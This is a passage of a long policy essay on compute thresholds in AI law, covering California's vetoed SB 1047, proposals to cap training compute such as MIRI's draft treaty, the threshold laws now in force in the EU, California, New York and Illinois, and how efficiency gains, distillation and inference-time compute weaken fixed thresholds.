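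The text of the final bill supports a limited form of Lofgren's worry. A company that sells access to a model can watch how people use it, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model if necessary. It can do none of these things after publishing the weights. The bill could therefore have allowed one company to offer its model as a service while forbidding another to publish the weights of an equally capable and dangerous model. It would have forbidden publication only if the open version posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. Still, some companies might have kept a safe model closed because they weren't sure how a court would judge the risk.

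Both sides misstated how much certainty the bill demanded. The firm claimed that developers had to prove their models could not possibly be used for any hazardous purpose. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, replied that the bill had "only ever asked for 'reasonable assurance'". The February text was stricter, since a developer making a positive safety determination had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of danger. But a developer could train and release a model without making that determination, so the firm's claim was wrong too. The final bill required only reasonable care.

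### The regulation of mathematics

Both versions counted operations, but neither restricted the publication of proofs, algorithms or training code. Horowitz's complaint about limits on how much mathematics people may do has some force against the February version, which could have forbidden a developer to start a particular computation. But that prohibition depended on danger rather than quantity, so a harmless run of 10^27 operations could have gone ahead while a dangerous run of 1.1 × 10^26 could not. The February version would also have covered any model that matched the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model, however few operations its training required.

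The final bill would have let a developer perform as many operations as it could pay for, but it could have stopped the developer from publishing the resulting weights. That restriction raises the question, which the *Bernstein* judges left open, of whether a file that only a computer can use is speech. The seven main objections listed at the start of the August letter are about costs, penalties, vague wording and open models, all of which were better grounds for opposing the bill than the charge that it banned mathematics.

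### Whether law should govern uses or models

Some critics made the more general argument that the law should regulate how people use AI rather than the models. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, compared a model to an electric motor, which can be used in a blender or a guided bomb. On this view, a motor maker cannot be expected to prevent every misuse, and a legislature that wants blenders to be safe should regulate the blenders themselves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued that safety is not a property of a model because it depends on context. For example, a model asked for a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the sender is advertising a product or trying to steal passwords.

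The firm's letter argued that federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks, so a new law aimed at the technology instead of the conduct would add little. It also argued that American software companies had prospered because they could research and publish freely and faced regulation only when a product reached consumers. SB 1047 would indeed have imposed duties on a developer that never sold its model, because the safety plan was due before training began.

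In reply, Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to commit the kinds of harm listed in the bill, and asked whether society should let large models make it "even easier and smoother" to shut down an electric grid or build a chemical weapon. In his July letter, he wrote that the big laboratories had already promised to do this kind of safety testing, and that neither investment firm had offered a realistic alternative for reducing the risk.

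Supporters also doubted that anyone could enforce rules about use. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that if developers may build a system unsafely, later rules about its use cannot control either the users or the system.

The case for regulating uses is convincing for most of what AI does. A model that screens job applicants can discriminate, but the employer decides how to use it, can check the results and can compensate the victims. The case is weaker for the disasters covered by SB 1047. Someone willing to kill thousands of people is already willing to break the law against murder, and no court can make up for the deaths. The motor comparison also leaves out products such as explosives and dangerous pathogens, which governments control at the source because acting later may be too late.

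People still disagree about how much a developer can find out and prevent. If tests before release can reveal that a model would help someone build a weapon, the developer is in the best position to act, and it makes sense to attach duties to models. If the danger depends mainly on tools, data and intentions that come later, the same tests will add a lot of paperwork but little safety. Wiener's bill was based on the assumption that tests could reveal enough to be worth requiring. In 2024 neither side had strong evidence about models of that size, because none were yet public.

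### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article on the bill, reports that it later passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day. Opposition had grown even though the bill had become milder.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that the central question was whether to set the threshold by the cost and number of computations or to evaluate a system's actual risks. He thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He did not describe the bill as a ban, a licensing system or an attack on mathematics.

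His other main objection resembled the argument for regulating uses. The bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Instead, he wrote, it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This criticism was fair for the planning and auditing duties, since a covered model used only to write birthday cards would have needed a safety plan and a yearly audit. But it did not apply to the prohibition on release, which depended entirely on the risk of catastrophe.

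One objection implied that the bill should cover more models, and the other that it should demand less of those already covered. The first also held a concession by Wiener against the bill, because the February version would have covered some cheaper models through its performance test, while the final version, with its $100 million floor, did not. Wiener cited that floor to reassure start-ups. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Wiener defended the bill to the end on the ground that the cost floors would exempt most start-ups.

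Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not. But he wanted any law to rest on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing. With the veto he announced a study of the capabilities and risks of leading models, which several academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, would lead.

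## Proposals that would have capped training compute

Since 2023, some campaigners and researchers have proposed legal limits on training compute above which nobody could train a model. These proposals can accurately be called bans, unlike SB 1047, which set no upper limit. No government has adopted such a limit.

### The calls of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter set no compute limit, though enforcing the pause would probably have required one. That limit would have been above 10^25 FLOP, since GPT-4 was the first model estimated to have used more than that in training.

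The signatories said laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their makers could understand or control, and that developers needed time to agree on safety rules that outsiders could audit. They asked companies to stop voluntarily, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. The letter also quoted OpenAI, which had written that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast their training compute grew.

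A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in TIME that six months was far too short. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and a "ceiling on how much computing power anyone is allowed to use" to train a model. Governments would lower the ceiling over time, because better algorithms would let developers get the same result from less computation. He allowed no exceptions for governments or armies, and was willing to have states use force to uphold the halt. He considered exempting models trained only on biological problems, but would have dropped the idea if it complicated matters. The essay set no number for the ceiling and didn't say which body would lower it.

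Conjecture, a London AI company whose leaders shared many of Yudkowsky's fears, took the argument to the British government. Its *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, published in July 2023, urged a new government team to adopt ambitious policies that anticipated progress in AI. That autumn, Andrea Miotti, who had worked at Conjecture and later ran the campaign group ControlAI, helped draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Its main provision was a ban on developing AI systems above a compute limit that the signatories would agree on. In a separate paper that autumn, Miotti and two colleagues proposed exempting one international laboratory from such a moratorium, making it the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

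### From Gladstone to *Keep the Future Human*

In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a small American company, published a report commissioned by the State Department. According to TIME, the report urged Congress to make it illegal to train a model using more computing power than a limit set by a new federal agency. That limit would perhaps be just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The agency could raise it if developers showed that the largest models were safe, or lower it if existing models turned out to be dangerous. Developers would also need the agency's permission to train models above a second, lower threshold. Gladstone presented these proposals as a matter of national security and argued that a cap would slow the race between developers.

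The report carried a notice that it did not represent the views of the State Department or the United States government, though readers could easily mistake it for government policy because the government had paid for it. Biden's order, which was government policy, required only reporting.

A month later the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a draft bill that sorted AI systems into tiers of concern, partly by training compute. Developers would have needed a permit from a new federal agency for the higher tiers, which made the bill stricter than SB 1047 but less strict than Gladstone's cap.

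ControlAI returned to the international approach that autumn with *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan to keep AI from causing human extinction. It proposed an international agreement to prevent the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, for at least 20 years. An international body would set and revise limits on training compute.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute director who agreed that AI is mostly multiplying tables of numbers, proposed worldwide limits of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running one. His training cap was ten times the reporting threshold in Biden's order, but it would also have counted the operations that other models use to produce a model's training data, and the operations behind those models in turn, back to the last point at which a person significantly changed the material.

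Aguirre also described how chips could enforce such limits. A chip could be permitted to do a fixed amount of training and would then stop until a regulator renewed the permission. Horowitz's complaint about how much mathematics people are allowed to do would fairly apply to such a chip.

### MIRI's limit of 10^24

The most detailed proposal came from MIRI in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a fifteen-article treaty for the United States and China, which other countries would later join. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. They argue that even a 10% chance of that would justify stopping until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

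The treaty would set these limits on training. The costs assume $2 per chip-hour and the same chip speed as in the earlier examples.

| Training compute | Approximate cost | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Up to $14,000 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | $14,000 to $1.4 million | Approval before training, then monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Above $1.4 million | Forbidden |
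| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Above $140,000 | Forbidden |

The second row is a strict permit threshold that would apply even to a university group with $20,000 to spend on chips. Before starting a training run, a developer would have to show its code, its data and an estimate of the operations to a new international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

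MIRI's treaty, in the third row, would cap training compute at 10^24 FLOP. The 405-billion-parameter model from the first section needs about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A trigger at 10^26 FLOP would not affect its developer, but under the treaty the same run would be 38 times the limit, and no report, safety plan or test result would make it legal. To comply, the developer could keep the model's size and train it on about 410 billion tokens, less than 3% of the original text, or keep all the text and shrink the model to about 11 billion parameters.

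People could keep using a large model that already existed when the treaty took effect, and they could train it further with up to 10^23 FLOP, or about 41 billion tokens. Scher and colleagues set this separate limit because developers had already published the weights of many large models, and no treaty could recall those weights. They counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025.

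The technical body could make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology, safety tests and other uses it considered safe, including for runs above 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would treat any unauthorised training over the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the model was harmless. Its definition of AI is also very wide, and Scher and colleagues concede that it may need narrowing to exclude spellcheckers.

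### Why the limit is so low

MIRI would have preferred to limit what models can do, but used compute as a substitute. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI chose a low threshold mainly because nobody knows how many operations it takes to reach dangerous abilities.

Developers have since trained models with hundreds of times more compute than the cap allows, and no catastrophe has followed, which suggests that 10^24 FLOP is well below the dangerous level for the methods of 2025. Scher and colleagues agree that it probably is, but they wanted a margin because algorithms would keep improving while governments negotiated. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP at the end of the talks would be more capable than one trained with the same compute at the start.

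Proponents also point out that arms-control treaties have set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the great powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and a 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A compute cap would take the same form as these limits, but the comparison is weaker on the danger, because everyone at those talks knew what a battleship or a nuclear bomb could do.

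The limits could change without a new treaty. The technical body would propose changes, and the United States and China, as the first members of an Executive Council, could each veto them. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Because both governments would have to agree, the limits would be hard to loosen but just as hard to tighten, which the designers expect to be necessary.

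### Counting and watching chips

A government can't see how many operations a company has performed, so the treaty would control the chips. Any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running 8-bit calculations efficiently, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so someone with a smaller, undeclared group of chips could not realistically break the cap.

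Owners could keep their chips. Large data centres would stay in place under inspection, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a shared building and use them remotely. Governments would update their registers of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Even broken chips would count until inspectors had certified their destruction.

Inspectors would then have to distinguish training from ordinary use, such as answering customers' questions with an existing model. They could watch through cameras, measure electricity use, or rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training a large model moves much more data between chips than running one. If nobody could verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

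Some of these powers would affect computing that has nothing to do with AI. The treaty's examples of monitored clusters include every supercomputer. A physicist could still use 10^25 operations to simulate a star, since the cap applies only to training, but inspectors would be monitoring the machine. Article VII would also let the technical body limit the number of operations per second that chips perform, the kind of speed limit on computers that critics of Biden's order had joked about.

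Scher and colleagues think the monitoring is practical because the chip industry is concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to print them. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that the supply chain gives governments real leverage, but doubts that countries can cooperate well enough to use it. Finding existing chips is harder than tracking new ones. MIRI estimates that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, might or might not find one with 1,000, and would struggle to find one with fewer than 100. The limit of 16 is well below the size that outsiders could reliably detect, so inspectors would depend on sales records, local police and informers.

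### Why a cap has to fall

Yudkowsky and MIRI both argue that a fixed cap would stop working, and the arithmetic is simple. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability have fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to

10^24 ÷ 3^t

after t years to keep the best permitted model equally capable. The table compares this with a single gaming graphics card that performs 10^14 FLOP/s.

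| Years after the start | Cap needed (FLOP) | Time for one gaming card to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 317 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 35 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 4 years |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 5 months |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 18 days |

The limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink at the same rate. After four years, a limit of 16 H100s would fall to a fifth of one H100. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at three to ten times the power of most consumer PC hardware, so by then the limit would apply to ordinary desktop computers.

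The strongest practical objection to a cap is that a rule that starts with companies spending millions of dollars could end with inspectors checking what people run at home, with each step justified by the original reasoning. Scher and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and consider it morally undesirable even if they could.

The cap would not have to start falling immediately, because it includes a safety margin. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP with 2025 methods. If methods become three times more efficient each year, the same model would take 10^24 FLOP a little over six years later, and only then would a fixed cap allow it. If the model takes 10^25 FLOP with 2025 methods, the margin lasts about two years. Nobody knows which figure is closer. The threefold rate is also an average over past language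 models, and it may slow as researchers use up the easier improvements.

It may also jump. In the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold saving on its own. Another discovery of that size would use up almost two years of margin at once. MIRI also notes that people learn from far less data than today's models, which suggests much more efficient methods are possible.

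### Restricting research on algorithms

If better algorithms are what make the cap fall, a government can either keep lowering the cap or try to stop the algorithms from improving. MIRI chose to restrict the research. Article VIII covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training across scattered computers or otherwise evading the limits
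- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would classify this research as either "controlled" or "prohibited". Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available for review. They would forbid prohibited research, including funding, teaching or publishing it. Each country would have an agency to punish violations. To check on one another, the United States and China could interview researchers, track where former AI scientists worked, and place auditors in some organisations.

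These restrictions come much closer to a ban on mathematics than any compute threshold does. Suppose a mathematician working only with pen and paper finds a method that trains language models with a tenth of the usual operations. A cap of 10^24 FLOP, or even of 10^20, would leave her free to publish the method and teach it to her students. Under Article VIII, officials could classify it as prohibited, and then she could do neither. Bernstein could apply for a licence, but no licence would be available for prohibited research.

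The treaty restricts only research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification, so it would not cover linear algebra in general. Textbooks on matrices could still be published, and most mathematicians would never be inspected. Some work would be hard to classify, though. A much faster way to multiply large matrices would help weather forecasters and engineers, but it would also make every language model cheaper to train, and officials would have to decide whether it met the treaty's criteria.

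Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend it as the only way to make the rest of the treaty last. Models improve through more compute and better algorithms, so if only compute were limited, they could still improve through better algorithms. Scher and colleagues also worry that someone will find an approach to AI that needs so little computation that no compute threshold would cover it.

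MIRI's precedents include the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons data, export controls on encryption and secrecy orders on patents, which are the measures that Andreessen and other critics of compute thresholds warned about. MIRI cites them to show that governments have been able to set up such controls, but says this does not prove the controls will work. Zimmermann's printed code and the rediscovery at MIT of GCHQ's secret method are reasons to doubt that they will.

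MIRI replies that relatively few people can do this kind of work. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and it expects most of them to obey the law. The chip controls would also hinder secret research, since a researcher with a new method would have trouble testing it at scale. But MIRI acknowledges that a few people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers would be very hard to detect, which is one of the dangers the research ban is meant to prevent.

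The treaty contains some safeguards. It permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate models and robots for specific tasks. Researchers could ask the technical body whether their work was restricted and request changes to the definitions. A researcher's own government could supervise any interview, and member countries would review the treaty every three years. Scher and colleagues intend the restrictions to end once scientists have a long record of solving the problems of controlling AI.

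These protections offer little to the person most affected. The body that applied the definitions could also rewrite them unless either of two governments vetoed the change, and only governments could bring a dispute under the treaty. A researcher who thought the officials had made a mistake would have to rely on her own country's courts. American courts might well help her, because a treaty cannot override the First Amendment and a ban on publishing a training method is a prior restraint.

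In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose argues that the world government needed to enforce a global moratorium would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. MIRI's treaty would not create a world government, but it would centralise chips, track scientists and give two powerful states a veto over research in every member country. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers. They think the alternative is worse, because whoever built a superintelligence that obeyed them, possibly fewer than ten people, would have far more power than any inspector. That argument persuades only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon, because those who think it distant or impossible would see little benefit from the surveillance.

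### Calls to slow down in 2025 and 2026

Most people who have called for a halt or a slowdown since then have not proposed a specific compute cap. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The statement defines superintelligence by its abilities and contains no compute cap. MIRI kept its cap of 10^24 FLOP when it published a short version of its treaty in May 2026.

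The best-known call of 2026 to pace AI development came from Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, would be among the first affected by a cap. According to the news agency ANI, his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. None of these is a compute cap, though companies could agree on one to coordinate their pace. So far Anthropic has committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman has promised that OpenAI will do the same.

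## Compute thresholds now in force

Two laws with a threshold on training compute were in force in December 2026: the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the four caps training or makes a developer wait for an official's approval. They are a better test of the critics' predictions than SB 1047, which never became law, or Biden's order, which lasted less than fifteen months.

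### What the four laws require

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue floor | None | $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | Same as California | Same as California |
| Duties of every developer above the threshold | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Publish a short report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days, make no false statements about catastrophic risk, protect whistleblowers | Publish a short report, report critical incidents within 72 hours, make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Same as California, but report incidents within 72 hours |
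| Extra duties above the revenue floor | None | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, report on risks from internal use | Same as California, and register every two years | Same as California, with the framework due from 2028, and also register every year and hire an outside auditor from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering |
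| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm on a large scale, if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may therefore have to give notice while the model is still training, but it can continue without waiting for a reply. It may also argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

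The Commission's most severe power is to require a provider to restrict a finished model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. That resembles SB 1047's prohibition on releasing dangerous models. But the Commission cannot use the power merely because a model is large, so a model trained with 10^27 FLOP can stay on sale if its provider meets the duties.

The three states define catastrophic risk in nearly identical terms. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines it as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

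A developer below the revenue floor has little to do before a release. Its report must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers, although in California employees can sue a smaller developer for retaliating against a whistleblower.

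A large developer must also publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. The states don't specify what test results a model must achieve, but they penalise a company that breaks its own framework. Suppose a company's framework says it will stop training any model that shows a certain hacking ability until it has improved its security. If the company continues training anyway, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company may rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

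SB 53 also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give more researchers access to large-scale computation. A state trying to restrict mathematics would be unlikely to do this, though the plan depends on the legislature funding it.

### Registration is not permission

One clause in the newer laws looks more like a permit requirement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has almost the same wording. Since developing a model includes training it, a large company that trains a frontier model in Albany without filing the statement will break the law.

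The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It does not describe the model or the planned training run, and neither law lets an official refuse a properly completed statement because the model seems too large or too dangerous. Bernstein's licence, by contrast, depended on an official's judgement about national security. Officials could conceivably abuse the requirement by demanding ever more information and calling each statement incomplete, since they decide what the form must contain. For now, developers only have to register, and may then train whatever they like.

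New York is preparing to enforce its law. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the registration portal is open and that the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. A spokesperson would not say how the state will deal with companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). At $1,000 a day, a year's delay would cost $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

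Critics who expected reporting rules to tighten can point to this sequence of laws. New York shortened California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and added registration. Illinois then added a yearly audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first such requirement in the country. But New York also softened its law before it took effect. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026) and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The duties have grown overall, but no state has moved from requiring information to requiring consent.

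### Training above the thresholds

Developers have released many models above the European threshold and several above the American one. By June 2025, two months before the European duties began, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models over 10^25 FLOP. It estimates that xAI used several times 10^26 FLOP to train each of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which it released in February and July 2025. The totals must now be considerably higher, since companies have kept releasing large models.

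The state laws have not stopped the largest companies from training models either. The Paypers lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that must register in New York, where the law covers only developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect.

Nearly all the counts rest on estimates. Meta disclosed enough about its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to calculate that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Only a handful of other developers have disclosed as much about models of this size, and xAI is not among them. For the rest, Epoch estimates compute from evidence such as the number of chips, the length of the training run and the company's remarks about earlier models. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which matters little for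 a model at five times the threshold but could put a borderline model on the wrong side.

The state laws do not require developers to publish their training compute. The EU requires providers to record it in technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request but must keep confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company that says nothing has stayed below the threshold or ignored the law.

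### Why a fixed threshold ages

The strongest technical objection to these laws is that training compute is a poor measure of danger and is getting worse, partly because of gains in algorithmic efficiency. Researchers remove useless text from the training data, waste fewer calculations and find network designs that learn faster, so a developer can get more from the same number of operations. By the estimate behind MIRI's treaty, the operations needed for a given level of ability fall about threefold a year.

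At that rate, matching the capability of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would take a twenty-seventh as much compute in 2026, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost would fall from $140 million to about $5 million. A fixed threshold would miss the 2026 model, although that model would be no safer than the original.

In December 2024 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. It uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek put the cost of the training at $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 outperformed Meta's 405-billion-parameter model on most benchmarks, though Meta had used more than eleven times as much compute just months before. The European presumption covers Meta's model but not V3.

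A developer can also improve a model greatly after the main training run. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, cite estimates that such improvements can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. These improvements usually add very little to the compute counted toward a threshold. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could therefore perform like one trained with 10^26 or more.

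### Learning from a larger model

Distillation lets a developer avoid much of the cost of training a capable model. The developer collects a large model's answers to many questions and trains a smaller model to imitate them. Every example contains a worked solution, so the smaller model can learn to solve hard problems without having to find the solutions first.

DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025. It used about 800,000 examples, mostly generated with its reasoning model R1, to train several smaller models that other companies had published, including one with 32 billion parameters. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, they came to 4 billion tokens. The arithmetic would then be:

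- generating the examples: 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 3 × 10^20 FLOP
- training the smaller model on them once: 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP.

The total is about 10^21 FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the European threshold. The state definitions count the smaller model's original training run, but that run was also far below 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek reported that the resulting model beat o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI had released four months earlier, on several mathematics and programming tests.

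The preamble to the European Act tries to account for artificial training data by counting the operations used to generate it. In this example, that adds only 3 × 10^20 operations. Most of the computation that made the data valuable went into training the large model, which the rule doesn't count. Anthony Aguirre's proposed cap would have counted it by tracing the operations back through every earlier model. That is more accurate but much harder to administer, since a developer may not know how another company trained the model that generated the data.

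New York's original RAISE Act also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the main threshold. The amended text has no such clause, and California never had one. Legislators knew this left out distilled models below the main threshold, and presumably accepted it because covering them would have brought in the smaller developers they had promised to spare.

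### Computing when a model is used

The thresholds also exclude operations that a model performs after training. A model can write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. Companies have relied heavily on these methods to improve performance since late 2024.

Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. A model that uses 405 billion parameters therefore needs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP for a 500-token answer, or roughly one second on an H100 running at 40% of its top speed. If the model reasons for 50,000 tokens, the chip needs 100 seconds. A hundred such attempts take under three chip-hours and cost less than $6, although chips usually work less efficiently when answering questions than in training. If one of those attempts finds a serious flaw in a bank's software, the danger may depend as much on the computation used for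 the attempts as on the original training run.

Training compute still matters. A weak model may fail a hard problem even after a hundred attempts, and a person without much money cannot run millions. But two models with the same training compute can now differ much more in practice than they would have in 2023. The state laws address this problem indirectly by requiring large developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally, but only for models whose training has already exceeded 10^26 operations.

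### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made an early case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that fixed thresholds were likely to fail. She pointed out that scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next token but are much less reliable at predicting which abilities will appear. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using measures that combine compute with other signs of risk.

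Hooker compared BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion parameters, to a later model that could outperform it with under 5% as many parameters. This is good evidence against judging models by their size, but a smaller model can take more compute to train. BLOOM took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters took about 7.2 × 10^23, nearly twice as much, because Meta trained it on some forty times more text. DeepSeek's V3 supports Hooker's argument better, since it outperformed a model that had used far more compute.

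Heim and Koessler thought that Hooker had raised relevant problems but misdescribed the thresholds' purpose. In their view, crossing a threshold should prompt a closer look, so that regulators learn about possible dangers and companies study them enough. It should not by itself determine which safeguards a model needs. A regulator could require some precautions at once, but should let the developer drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary.

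The state laws follow this design fairly closely. They use compute and revenue to determine which companies are covered, and each company then sets its own capability thresholds and decides what safeguards to adopt when a model crosses them. If a huge model turns out to be harmless, its developer has lost some time on tests and paperwork. The European duties are heavier, but how much a provider must do to reduce a model's risks still depends on those risks.

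This answers the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, but it doesn't help with dangerous models that fall below them. No state requires a developer whose models all fall below 10^26 operations to look for the dangers that would justify safeguards. Hooker was right about this weakness, and the efficient and distilled models released since her essay have made it more serious.

### Other ways to draw the line

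Heim and Koessler discuss several measures that track risk more closely. One is effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for better methods. With a threefold improvement each year, it could be written as

effective compute = training compute × 3^t,

where t is the number of years since a reference date. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would then count as 2.7 × 10^26 in 2023 terms and would cross an American threshold set in that year. But the threefold figure is an average. A developer with an unusually good method would have to reveal it before anyone could calculate the correct adjustment, and a developer using old methods would get credit for progress it had not made.

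Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about. Trump's June 2026 order took this approach to hacking capabilities. But a test requires a trained model, so a company cannot use one to decide which precautions to take before training begins. Heim and Koessler would keep compute as the first stage and use capability tests as the second.

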